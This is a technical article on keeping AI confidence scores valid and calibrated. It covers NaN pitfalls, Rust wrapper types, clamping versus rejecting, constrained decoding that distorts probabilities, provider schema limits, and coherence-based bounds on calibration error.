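Probabilities of 0 and 1 also cause trouble in later calculations. New evidence changes a probability by multiplying its odds, p/(1 − p), by some factor. Odds of 0 always stay at 0, so no evidence can correct a mistaken 0. Statisticians call the advice to avoid both extremes Cromwell's rule. The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, and Li and colleagues limited probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 before computing log-odds. A wider range gives extreme answers more weight, since 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6 and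 0.999 has log-odds of 6.9.

Checked answers suggest a sensible upper limit on confidence. If n answers are checked and none are wrong, an error rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible. For 400 answers this is 0.75%, so that record gives little basis for reporting confidence above 0.99.

A confidence of exactly 1 can be right when a rule's result is certain. Anno defines a constant confidence of 1.0 for entities it finds by matching a text pattern. If a pattern matches ten digits in a row, the text certainly contains ten digits, but they may not be a phone number, so 1.0 is too high a confidence that they are one.

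### NaN and missing values

Floating-point arithmetic returns NaN ("not a number") for calculations such as 0/0. Averaging the confidence values of an empty batch therefore produces NaN. A softmax that exponentiates large inputs directly can also produce it, because exp(1000) is too large to store and becomes infinity, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN.

Any test of whether NaN is less than, greater than or equal to a number is false. A program with the rule "if the confidence is below 0.8, send the ticket to a person, otherwise forward it" will therefore forward a ticket whose confidence is NaN. With the rule "if the confidence is at least 0.8, forward it, otherwise send it to a person", the same ticket goes to a person. For the same reason, a range check that refuses values below 0 or above 1 lets NaN through, while one that accepts only values that are at least 0 and at most 1 keeps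 it out. The Rust library *higher-graphen-core 0.3.0* (docs.rs) also tests explicitly that the value is finite, which makes the intention clear to the next programmer.

A missing value has to be handled separately because there is no number to check. Extend's *Confidence Scores*, the documentation for a service that extracts data from documents, says the company is phasing out one of its two confidence fields, which returns null (no value) in newer versions. A customer's program that converts null to 0 will start sending every document for review after the update. GEPA's conversion function avoids this by declaring that both its input and its output may be missing.

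### Checks, wrapper types and refinement types

The simplest protection is a runtime check, a line of code that tests the value while the program runs. Dedoc's check accepts a value only if it lies between 0 and 1, so NaN fails it. But the check uses Python's "assert" statement, which Python skips when the program runs with the optimization option. A runtime check also tests the value at only one point in the program, so any other function that receives the value as a plain number has to repeat the check or rely on one made elsewhere.

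A wrapper type makes the check harder to forget. In Rust it can look like this:

```rust
pub struct Confidence(f64); // code outside this module cannot set the number

impl Confidence {
    pub fn new(value: f64) -> Option<Confidence> {
        if value >= 0.0 && value <= 1.0 {
            Some(Confidence(value))
        } else {
            None
        }
    }
}
```

Code elsewhere can obtain a Confidence only through "new", which returns nothing for 1.5 or NaN. The compiler reports an error if a programmer passes a plain number to a function that takes a Confidence. Anno's documentation calls Confidence a "witness type" because the existence of a value proves that it is valid.

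*mimir_core/confidence.rs* on docs.rs goes further and stores the confidence as a whole number from 0 to 65,535, which it divides by 65,535 to get the value. A confidence of 0.95 is stored as 62,258. Every 16-bit number is then in range, and NaN can't be represented. This limits values to steps of about 0.000015, which is still far more precision than is justified for most confidence values.

A refinement type attaches a condition to an ordinary type, for example

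{c : number | 0 ≤ c ≤ 1}.

Tools such as Liquid Haskell pass these conditions to a solver, which tries to prove them before the program runs. Suppose a function is declared to return a result of this type and computes (a + b)/2 from two confidence values. Because a and b are at most 1, the solver can prove that the result is too, and the tool accepts the function. If the function computes a + b instead, the proof fails, since a = b = 1 gives 2, and the programmer gets an error.

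The solver can't determine in advance what number a model will send over the network, so the program still needs a runtime check when the number arrives. After that check, the solver can treat the condition as established. The condition can also require that the top probability be at least 1/K or that a list add up to 1. However, a calculation that gives exactly 1 on paper may give 1.0000000000000002 on a computer because of floating-point rounding, and a solver that uses exact arithmetic won't detect the difference.

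Rust's own compiler does not check such conditions. docs.rs' *Crate unit_intervals* describes a library's optional constructors, which skip the check and rely on the caller to have already proved the value valid. With a refinement type, a solver would check that proof.

### Rejecting and clamping

A constructor that receives an invalid value can reject it or clamp it. Mimir_core rejects, with separate errors for values out of range and for NaN. Anno clamps, according to the source code in docs.rs' *anno 0.9.0*:

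| Input | Mimir_core | Anno 0.9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | error: out of range | 1.0 |
| 97 | error: out of range | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | error: out of range | 0.0 |
| NaN | error: not a number | 0.0 |
| infinity | error: out of range | 1.0 |

Clamping functions differ in how they handle infinity. The one in docs.rs' *Struct UnitInterval* turns it into 0.0, so if a developer switches from anno to this type, the same failed calculation gets the lowest value instead of the highest.

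Programmers can't tell from a constructor's name how it handles an out-of-range value. In an earlier version of anno, "new" returned nothing for 1.5, and programmers who wanted clamping had to call "saturating". In version 0.9.0, "new" clamps the value. docs.rs' *Crate unit_interval* describes a library in which "new" stops the program if the value is out of range.

Clamping destroys the evidence that an evaluator would need to find the fault. Suppose a system sends percentages between 50 and 99 for 1,000 tickets, and a clamping constructor turns all of them into 1.0. If 850 answers are right, the model will appear overconfident by 15 percentage points and unable to rank its answers, though the original percentages may have been perfectly calibrated. If the constructor also turns NaN into 0.0, it can make the model look underconfident. An evaluator who finds 40 answers at 0.0, of which 34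 are right, may conclude that the model is underconfident when the real cause is 40 failed calculations.

Rejecting a confidence value can also distort an evaluation if the program drops the answer along with it. Suppose the calculation fails on 50 long tickets out of 1,000, and the model is right on 60% of these and on 92% of the rest. The measured accuracy on the remaining 950 tickets is 92%, but the accuracy on all 1,000 is 90.4%.

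The better policy is to reject the confidence but keep the answer. The program also records the original value and the reason for the rejection, and sends the ticket to a person. Clamping is reasonable when rounding can explain the excess, as with 1.0000000000000002. A program can clamp values that fall outside the limits by no more than a billionth and reject any that are further out.

### Arithmetic on confidence values

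Once a program has valid values, it often combines them. Two models might give the same ticket probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for billing. Several common operations always keep the result between 0 and 1, but they give very different results:

| Operation | Result | Event whose probability it can be |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.75 | a model picked at random is right |
| Geometric mean, √(ab) | 0.73 | none in general |
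| Product, ab | 0.54 | two separate answers are both right, if their errors are independent |
| a + b − ab | 0.96 | at least one of two separate answers is right, if their errors are independent |
| Sum of log-odds | 0.93 | the ticket belongs to billing, if the models use independent evidence and both outcomes were equally likely beforehand |

A weighted average stays in range if no weight is negative and the weights add to 1. To add log-odds, the program converts 0.9 and 0.6 to 2.20 and 0.41, adds them to get 2.60, and converts back with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If billing tickets were rare, it would also have to subtract the log-odds of their starting probability once.

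The formula a + b − ab can also combine degrees of trust. *Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) defines confidence as trust in a piece of information, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means accepting it completely. Going 0.9 of the way to full trust and then 0.6 of the remaining way gives 0.96. Converting each trust value s to −ln(1 − s) gives a scale from 0 to infinity on which two values add. Someone can place little trust in a source and still think its statement is probably true, so a trust value can't be used as a probability even though both range from 0 to 1.

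Other operations can produce values outside the interval. Adding a bonus of 0.08 for a known customer raises 0.97 to 1.05. Linear extrapolation that starts at 0.6 and moves 1.5 times the distance to 0.9 also gives 1.05. rms-nav's *Source code for spindoctor.nav_technique.confidence* applies bonuses more safely by adding the contributions first and then passing the total through the sigmoid function, which keeps the result in range however many contributions there are. Developers still need to check the size of each bonus against outcomes.

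Clamping in the middle of a calculation is riskier than clamping at the end. In anno 0.9.0, adding two confidence values with a plus sign gives an ordinary number that may exceed 1, such as 1.5. But if a programmer sums a list and asks for the total as a Confidence, the library clamps any total above 1 to 1.0. Dividing the clamped total by the number of values then gives wrong averages that are still valid confidence values: 0.5 instead of 0.75 for 0.9 and 0.6, and 0.1 instead of 0.9 for ten values of 0.9.

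Exact zeros and ones can also break the sum of log-odds. If one model reports 1 and the other 0, the sum is infinity minus infinity, which evaluates to NaN. Anno's function for converting log-odds turns NaN into 0.0, so when the two models completely disagree, the result is certainty that the ticket does not belong to billing.

When the two models rely on the same evidence, adding their log-odds causes an error that is harder to notice. If the second model is a copy of the first and both report 0.9, the sum of their log-odds converts to a confidence of 0.988. This value passes any range check, but if the first model is calibrated, only 90% of such tickets belong to billing.

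## Making a model produce only values in the range

A range check can reject an invalid value only after the system has produced it. Developers can also build the range into the system, either in the calculation that turns scores into probabilities or in the software that picks each token of a written reply. These methods provide different guarantees, and some change the confidence values they let through.

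### Sigmoid and softmax

The last layer of a neural network produces scores that can be any number. For a yes/no question, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns one score z into a probability. A score of 0 gives 0.50, a score of 3.5 gives 0.97 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The result always lies between 0 and 1 because exp(−z) is positive, which makes the denominator greater than 1.

Softmax does the same for a list of options, by dividing each exp(z) by their total:

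| Option | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 5.0 | 148.41 | 0.971 |
| Technical | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.018 |
| Accounts | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.011 |
| Total | | 152.78 | 1 |

Each exponential is positive and is part of the total, so each probability lies between 0 and 1, and the probabilities add up to 1. With two options, softmax gives the same result as the sigmoid of the difference between the scores. Scores of 5.0 and 1.5 differ by 3.5, so the first option gets a probability of 0.97.

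This guarantee holds for every input, including a ticket full of random characters. Only the computer's arithmetic can break it, as when very large scores overflow and produce NaN. Programmers prevent that by first subtracting the largest score from all the scores, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Rounding can also produce values that the formula excludes. For example, the sigmoid of 40 rounds to exactly 1 in double precision.

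The subtraction does not change the probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −5.0, −9.0 and −9.5 give the same three probabilities as the scores in the table. Even if three low scores meant that the ticket fitted none of the departments, billing would still get a probability of 0.971.

### How typed decision models read their answer

Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) explain step by step in *GLiDE* how they turned a language model into a typed decision model. In their example, a parcel arrived damaged and a support agent has four possible actions. The prompt gives each action a letter and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token a language model would write is one of the letters.

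GLiDE turns the 5,120 numbers that the network computed at this last position into 255 scores, one for each code that an option can have. An ordinary language model would score about 248,000 tokens at this step. The software keeps the scores of the four options in the request and applies softmax to them, which gives 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalating the case and 0.04 for asking for more information.

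This calculation cannot produce a fifth action or a probability of 1.5. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) call a malformed answer "unrepresentable" in *this-that-model-1.0*, which describes another typed decision model. In GLiDE, the changes that let every token draw on the whole prompt also left the model unable to write text.

Other models compute their scores differently. The method in *General Decision Models* (2026) keeps a language model's original output layer and restricts it to the labels of the valid options, which requires no new parameters. Laya puts a marker token before each option and scores the markers. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a method for labels several tokens long. It scores each label as a continuation of the prompt and divides the score by the label's number of tokens, so that long labels are not at a disadvantage. All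 of these methods then normalize the scores over the list of options. TypeSafe has not published Jev's method.

Normalizing can hide a poor match between the listed options and what the model would otherwise write. Suppose an ordinary language model gave the four letters probabilities of 0.0064, 0.0021, 0.0011 and 0.0004, with the remaining 0.99 on other text. The four add up to 0.01, and dividing each by this total gives GLiDE's 0.64, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.04. The caller would see the same response if the letters had accounted for all the probability.

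The model can assign that probability to an option such as "none of these", provided it has learned when to choose that option. Cheng and colleagues added such an option to some of their training questions and removed the correct answer from exactly those where the model should decline. If they had offered the option only when it was right, the model could have learned to choose it whenever it appeared.

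Guaranteeing a valid output also doesn't improve the model's choice. As *Decision Models* (2026) puts it, "A legal output can still be incorrect". Tang and Zheng describe a study that left a model's weights unchanged and compared reading its scores for the options with letting it write its most probable answer. Both methods gave the same answer whenever the written one was valid, so the entire gain from reading the scores came from replies that had been invalid.

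### Masking tokens with a grammar

When a language model writes its confidence as text, no final calculation keeps the number in range. Software can instead restrict which tokens the model may write, a method called constrained decoding. The developer supplies a grammar, a formal description of every valid reply, and the software uses it to work out which tokens may come next.

A grammar can limit the output to values from 0.00 to 1.00 with two decimal places. Assuming for simplicity that each character is one token, the software first sets the probability of every token except "0" and "1" to zero, which is called masking. It then rescales the two remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and draws a token. The next token must be a decimal point, followed by any two digits if the first token was "0" or by two zeros if it was "1".

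Masking blocks tokens that break the format, but it doesn't ensure that the reply finishes. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that keeps opening new braces in JSON. The mask allows each brace, but the result is invalid if the reply reaches its length limit before the model closes them all. In the paper's tests on function calls in JSON, with a limit of 128 tokens, about 95% of the masked replies satisfied the constraint. A stricter mask, which also removes tokens that leave too little room to finish, raised this to 100%. Masking slowed generation by 8%, and the stricter version slowed it by 10%.

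Commercial services have further exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the required format, and the service still returns a success code. A program should therefore check why the reply ended before it reads the confidence.

### A minimum and maximum in the schema

Developers who use a hosted model usually send a JSON schema, which lists the fields of the reply and their types, and the provider turns it into a grammar. The schema language has keywords for numeric limits, so a developer can declare a confidence field as a number with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Providers treat these keywords very differently.

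Anthropic's API rejects a schema that contains them. So does Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models from several companies, according to AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*. The other entries below come from *Provider Comparison*, an older source published by dottxt, which sells a competing product.

| Service | What happens to a minimum and maximum | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, schema sent directly | the service returns an error | 1 December 2026 |
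| Anthropic, through most of its programming libraries | the library moves the limits into the field's text description | 1 December 2026 |
| Anthropic, through its Java library | the library rejects the schema before sending it | 25 October 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | the service returns an error | 25 November 2026 |
| OpenAI, Google's Gemini and dottxt | supported, according to dottxt | 26 February 2026 |

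When a library moves the limits into the description, text such as "{maximum: 1}" becomes an instruction that the model might not follow. The grammar then guarantees only that the field contains a number. Some libraries also check the reply against the original limits after generation.

According to dottxt, Gemini silently ignores keywords it doesn't support, including the one for an exclusive maximum. A developer who uses that keyword to rule out a confidence of exactly 1 could still get a 1, and would see no error showing that the limit had no effect. A developer can quickly test any provider by setting limits that exclude the obvious answer, such as 0.30 to 0.40 for a very easy question, and checking whether the reply stays within them.

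Many schemas set no limits on confidence values. One of Anthropic's examples, for classifying customer feedback, requires only that the "confidence" field be a number, so 0.97, 97 and −3 would all satisfy the schema.

Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock both enforce patterns for text, so a developer can work around the missing numeric limits by declaring the confidence as text that matches `^0\.\d\d$` (a zero, a point and two digits) and then converting it to a number. This pattern allows values from 0.00 to 0.99 and excludes 1, a confidence few systems can justify.

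The schema can also change what the number refers to. Anthropic's models output required fields before optional ones. If a developer makes "confidence" required and "department" optional, the model outputs the confidence value before it outputs a department.

### Checking the reply and trying again

The oldest method is to let the model write freely, check the reply, and ask again if the check fails. It works with any model and never lets an invalid value through, but it may never produce a valid one. If the share of valid replies is a, the program needs 1/a attempts on average. When 90% of replies are valid, that is 1.1 attempts, and three attempts in a row fail about once in a thousand times. When 30% are valid, it is 3.3 attempts, and three in a row fail about a third of the time.

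Dang and colleagues call this rejection sampling and use it as their standard of accuracy because it preserves the relative probabilities of the valid replies. That holds only if each attempt repeats the same request with some randomness. Without randomness, the model will usually repeat its mistake. If the program adds a message such as "your confidence was out of range", the changed context can change the confidence the model gives.

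The developer also has to decide what happens when no attempt succeeds. Unusable replies include a refusal, empty text and a plausible word that is not one of the allowed values, according to Cheng and colleagues. The program can let the case through, block it or try again. Cheng and colleagues observe that programmers usually make this choice once, quickly, while writing an error handler.

Scoring software can also count a failed reply as a wrong answer. In Cheng and colleagues' measurements, a leading model seemed to score 0.208 on a task where its accuracy is 0.909, because the software had counted cut-off replies as errors.

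### How masking changes the confidence

Masking may be faster than retrying, but the two can produce very different values because masking checks only one token ahead. Dang and colleagues show this with a model that writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, under the rule that exactly one digit must be 1. The valid strings are 001, 010 and 100. The unrestricted model writes them equally often, so each should have a probability of 1/3.

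With masking, the first digit is still 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, since both can lead to a valid string. After a 1, the remaining digits must both be 0, so 100 has probability 1/2. After a 0, the string can be 001 or 010, which together have the remaining 1/2.

| String | Correct probability | Probability with masking | Share of probability kept at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1, 1, 1/2 |
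| 010 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1, 1, 1/2 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

The last column shows why the error occurs. At each step, the software divides by the share of probability left after masking. It divides more times when generating 100 than when generating the other two strings, so 100 gains probability and the others lose it.

The same mechanism can turn a low confidence into certainty. In this invented example, a model is about to state its confidence that a ticket belongs to billing. It tends to write percentages, but the grammar allows only 0.00 to 0.99 and 1.00:

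| First token | Reply it would begin | Model's probability | Probability after masking | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | 85 percent | 0.60 | 0 | none |
| "0" | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| "1" | 15 percent | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The mask removes the "8", and dividing the remaining probabilities, 0.30 and 0.10, by their total of 0.40 gives 0.75 and 0.25. When the model writes a "1", it would normally continue to "15 percent", but the grammar allows only ".00". A quarter of the samples therefore give a confidence of 1.00, which the unrestricted model never gives. The average confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.89, and every value passes the range check.

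Always taking the most probable token avoids the problem for this ticket, because "0" is more probable than "1" after masking. But on a ticket where "15 percent" is the most likely reply, "1" may well be more probable, and the software will then report 1.00 every time. It would therefore report false certainty on the tickets about which the model was least confident.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a distortion of this kind in a real model that was completing a line of code to compute the rank of a matrix. The model gave a probability of 57.44% to "matrix_rank", which no longer existed in that version of the library, 19.21% to its replacement, "linalg.matrix_rank", and 0.20% to "matrix_power", which does something else. The mask allowed "matrix", because valid names start that way, and blocked "rank" only after the model had chosen "matrix". This raised the probability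 of "matrix_power" from 0.20% to 57.70%.

Masking can also make the answer worse. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 500 mathematics problems with a plain prompt, with a prompt that described the required JSON, and with that same JSON prompt plus masking. Describing the format lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and masking lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points. The largest model's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.8% when the prompt described the format, and to 47.6% when masking was added.

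Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to steps at which the mask keeps very little of the model's probability. The format may also contribute. In one of their examples it has a single field for the answer, so a masked model has to answer at once, while an unmasked model can work through the problem first. The effect on accuracy should be much smaller for a short confidence field that follows a finished answer.

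### A fixed list of levels

The simplest way to prevent the false 1.00 is to remove 1.00 from the grammar. A developer can do this by listing the allowed values in the schema, such as 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. These all start with "0", so the model can't output the "1" that led to 1.00. Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock accept lists of numbers in a schema, but reject a minimum and maximum.

Using coarse levels worsens the Brier score only slightly. With ten levels 0.10 apart, rounding moves a confidence by at most 0.05. By the decomposition of the Brier score, this adds at most 0.0025 to the expected score of a calibrated system, and about 0.0008 on average if the confidence values are spread evenly. The lost precision matters more near the top, where 0.95 has to represent error rates of both 5% and 0.5%. If software acts on that difference, the list needs additional levels such as 0.98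 and 0.99.

Levels written as decimals still take several tokens, so masking can still distort their relative probabilities. Giving each level a one-token code, such as the letters A to J, removes this distortion. The software then masks only once, and dividing each remaining probability by their total gives exactly the model's probabilities for the levels, given that it picks one of them. However, the model has to connect each letter with a number. Models can also favor an option because of its position in the list, which is why Allahyar and colleagues shuffled the options during training.

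When each level is a single token, software that can read the token probabilities can use all of them instead of sampling one level. Allahyar and colleagues give an example of five ordered levels with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.20. If the levels stood for confidence values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the most probable value would be 0.7 and the probability-weighted average would be 0.63. The average always stays within the range of the levels and changes smoothly as the probabilities shift.

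Levels can also be words, such as "likely" and "very likely". Anthropic warns that its service doesn't guarantee their capitalization, so a reply may contain "Very Likely" when the schema has "Very likely". A program that requires an exact match would reject this value.

### Reducing the distortion

Masking does little harm when the model would have used the right format anyway. If the prompt asks for a decimal between 0 and 1, the first token might be "0" with probability 0.97, "8" with 0.02 and "1" with 0.01. In the example above, the share of false 1.00s would drop from 25% to about 1%. Describing the format adds a few input tokens and may cause the small loss of accuracy that Reddy and colleagues measured for such descriptions. Anthropic's service adds a format description to the prompt automatically.

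The field's name also acts as an instruction, since the model writes it before the value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, changed one field name from "steps" to a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning, without changing the reply's structure. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. Le didn't test confidence values, but the result suggests that renaming "confidence" to "probability_that_the_department_is_right" could change the values a model gives. Developers should treat the name as part of the prompt and test again when they change it.

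Reddy and colleagues propose letting the model write an unconstrained draft first, then produce the structured reply with the draft in view. The draft already contains an answer, so the model only has to copy it into the format and the mask removes less. When they asked for x in 3(2x − 1) = 81, masking alone gave the wrong answer, 27, with a probability of 0.46, while adding a draft gave the correct answer, 14, with a probability close to 1.

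Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. It didn't recover all of the lost accuracy. The largest model reached 58.6% on the 500 mathematics problems, compared with 76.0% with a plain prompt. The method requires a second round of generation, although a smaller model can do the formatting. For a confidence value, the draft would contain "15 percent", and the second step would convert it to 0.15.

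A developer who controls the sampling can also correct the probabilities. In the example with three digits, multiplying the shares of probability kept at each step gives weights of 1/2 for 001 and 010 and 1/4 for 100. Multiplying these weights by the masked probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 gives 1/8 each, so the three strings are equally likely again. Sequential Monte Carlo, which Dang and colleagues improve, extends several partial replies in parallel, weights them by such shares, and repeatedly replaces the low-weight ones with copies of the others.

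Li and colleagues' AdapTrack backtracks instead. When the mask blocks most of what the model would write next, AdapTrack usually discards the earlier token that led there and draws another. In the matrix function example, it would keep the first token, "matrix", less than 1% of the time.

These methods need access to the model's token probabilities at every step, which rules out most hosted services. Dang and colleagues' most accurate version made generation 3 to 10 times slower per token, and with 16 parallel replies it raised accuracy on function calls from 69.7% to about 71.5%. That is a lot of computation for one short number. There are only 101 valid values from 0.00 to 1.00, so software can compute the model's probability for each complete value and divide each by their sum, which gives the correct distribution directly.

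Even a perfect correction recovers only what the model would have written in the required format. In the billing example, the valid replies are all 0.85, so correct sampling would exclude 1.00 but also 0.15. Retrying would also lose 0.15, and it would discard 70% of the replies. A program that accepts "85 percent" and "15 percent" and converts them to decimals keeps all three replies, including the low-confidence one.

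## What staying in range shows about calibration

A system that can output only values from 0 to 1 avoids the miscalibration that comes from confidence values outside that range. The share of right answers is always between 0 and 1, so a confidence of 1.2 is at least 0.2 too high, and a confidence of −0.1 is at least 0.1 too low.

### The least error an invalid value can cause

This sets a lower limit on the expected calibration error. Suppose a fraction m of a system's confidence values lie at least d outside the interval from 0 to 1. Each of them has a gap of at least d between confidence and accuracy, and the other gaps can't be negative, so

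calibration error ≥ m × d.

If 10% of the answers have a confidence of 1.2, the calibration error is at least 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, even if all of these answers are right and the other 90% are perfectly calibrated. If only 85% of the answers at 1.2 are right, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy is 0.35, and they add 0.035 to the error.

An evaluator can compute this limit without checking any answers, but it applies to groups of answers with exactly the same confidence. Suppose a system is always right and gives half its answers a confidence of 1.2 and the other half 0.8. An evaluator who puts them all in one group will find a mean confidence of 1, an accuracy of 1 and no gap, although every confidence value is off by 0.2.

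### Why clamping lowers the Brier score

Clamping 1.2 to 1 brings it closer to the outcome whether the answer is right (1) or wrong (0), so the Brier score falls in both cases:

| Answer | Score at 1.2 | Score at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.04 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1.44 | 1 |

The same is true of any confidence c above 1. With a as the outcome, clamping lowers the score by

(c − a)² − (1 − a)² = (c − 1)(c + 1 − 2a).

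The first factor is positive because c is above 1. The second is c − 1 for a right answer and c + 1 for a wrong one, so it is positive too. A symmetric calculation covers values below 0.

The guarantee is weak because the clamped value only has to be better than the raw number, which may have been terrible. If 85% of the answers with a raw confidence of 1.2 are right, clamping to 1 reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.35 to 0.15, but the confidence is still too high.

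An invalid confidence can get a better logarithmic score than any valid one. A right answer at 1.2 scores −ln(1.2) = −0.18, while the best valid score is 0. A wrong answer at 1.2 has no score, because the logarithm of −0.2 is undefined. If a program skips undefined results when it averages, a faulty system can appear to beat a perfect one. The range check therefore has to come before the scoring.

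*Linear Probability Forecasting* (2010) contains a version of the clamping result for whole lists. For any list of numbers, the closest valid probability distribution has a Brier score at least as good, whatever the outcome. Take three mutually exclusive labels with probabilities of 0.80, 0.24 and 0.10, which add up to 1.14, the average total that Li and colleagues got from Jev. Subtracting a third of the excess from each gives the closest valid list, which is 0.753, 0.193 and 0.053. The Brier score, summed over the labels, falls by 0.0065 whichever label is right.

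Dividing each value by their total is the more common repair, but it has no such guarantee. Here it gives 0.702, 0.211 and 0.088, which raises the Brier score from 0.108 to 0.141 if the first label is right.

### Coherence

The probability theorist Bruno de Finetti used arguments of this kind to justify the rules of probability. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. For one uncertain event, the coherent values are exactly the numbers from 0 to 1, so a range check is the simplest test of coherence.

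*Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) compares de Finetti's two definitions of coherence. The first rules out betting prices that guarantee a loss. For example, someone who accepts 1.2 as a fair price for a bet that pays 1 when the answer is right loses at least 0.2 whatever happens. The second rules out any set of forecasts if another set would get a better Brier score in every possible case. A confidence of 1.2 fails this test because a confidence of 1 scores better whether the answer is right or wrong.

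Probabilities can pass the range check one by one and still be incoherent together. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give an example with two events, where the first can happen only if the second does. At a support desk, the first could be that a customer was charged twice and the second that the ticket concerns billing. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 are incoherent, because a double charge can't be more likely than a billing problem. Their total Brier score is worse than that of 0.60 and 0.90 in all three possible cases:

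| What turns out to be true | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.60 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Double charge, so also billing | 0.205 | 0.170 |
| Billing, but no double charge | 1.105 | 0.370 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.170 |

For every incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one that scores better in every possible case. No such alternative exists for a coherent forecast. De Finetti proved this for the squared score, and Predd and colleagues extended it to every continuous, strictly proper score, including the logarithmic one. The proof resembles the one for clamping. Each possible case is a point whose coordinates are 0 or 1, and the coherent forecasts fill the shape between these points. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point of that shape brings it closer to every possible case, with distance defined to suit the score. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results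 for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that condition optimal.

Software can improve its probabilities without making them fully coherent. The algorithm in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* enforces a few logical constraints at a time, and each step improves the Brier score regardless of which events occur.

Coherence can also reveal miscalibration without labelled data. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves that if the answers to each of several questions are calibrated, their averages must be coherent. In Li and colleagues' test, at most one label could be right for each item, so the average total of 1.14 was at least 0.14 too high. Divided among the three questions, this gives an average calibration error of at least 0.047 per question. This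 lower bound doesn't show which of the questions had the error.

Kato computed more refined limits of this kind for four systems, including a commercial decision model, on two classification datasets. One of the eight combinations of system and dataset did not get past the pilot stage. The limits for the other seven were all above zero, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194.

The averages matter because calibrated answers can contradict each other on every ticket. In an example adapted from Kato, half the tickets concern billing. When asked "Is this about billing?", a model always answers 0 or 1 and is always right. When asked "Is this about something else?", it always answers 0.5. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet the two probabilities always add up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. Counting contradictions therefore doesn't measure miscalibration.

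TypeSafe's documentation called Jev calibrated but advised users not to expect its answers to separate questions to obey arithmetic identities. Kato reports that the documentation showed a question and its negation whose probabilities added up to 1.19. The two statements are compatible as long as such discrepancies cancel out on average. The discrepancies Li and colleagues found did not cancel out, so Jev's answers to those questions can't all have been calibrated.

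### Valid values can be badly miscalibrated

A range check uses only the confidence values, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. A system that is always wrong with a confidence of 1 passes the check, even though its calibration error is 1, the highest that valid values allow. For a single uncertain question, Kato shows that no test without outcomes can do better than a range check. The outcomes could have come from coin tosses weighted with whatever valid probabilities the system reported, which would make the system calibrated.

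In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in typed decision models, using 1,200 yes/no questions about invoices, records of AI agents' work, security alerts and customer service. Each option had a name and a definition. For one question, "no" meant "No human attention is warranted" and "yes" meant "A human should inspect this run". They then swapped the definitions and left everything else unchanged, so that in this example "yes" meant that no attention was warranted. A model that uses the definitions should now return the other name.

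Jev often stuck with the same name, which reversed its decision. It changed the definition it chose in 32.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% when the options had the neutral names 0 and 1. When Sun and colleagues repeated the same requests, at most 1.3% of its decisions changed. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, fell from 71.3% to 51.6%. Guessing would give 50%.

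The AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.581. In this experiment, it measures how well the probabilities separate positive cases from negative ones, not right answers from wrong ones. For Laya, it fell from 0.938 to 0.232, so the model ranked most pairs of positive and negative cases in the wrong order, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

Both models always returned one of the listed options, so neither made any type errors. Sun and colleagues did not measure calibration error, but a model that follows names alone would give the same names the same probabilities after the swap. If its answers at 0.97 had been right 97% of the time, they would now be right 3% of the time, but the confidence values would still pass a range check.

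Few developers would define "yes" to mean no, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use. The experiment does show that the name can outweigh the definition when the two conflict. As one remedy, Sun and colleagues suggest using neutral names and putting the meaning in the definitions. This did not lower Jev's accuracy on yes/no questions. But on questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the names with letters lowered Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%, so developers should test the change first.

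These results limit what TypeSafe can claim for Jev. In the announcement, Almeida wrote that Jev "can't" hallucinate and never makes type errors. The claim about type errors follows from how such a model produces its output. The claim about hallucination is true only if hallucinating means inventing an answer outside the list. Most people also use the word for a false statement made with confidence, and Jev can produce those. In the probability puzzle that Imperatrice and colleagues tested, it gave the wrong option an average probability above 0.97.

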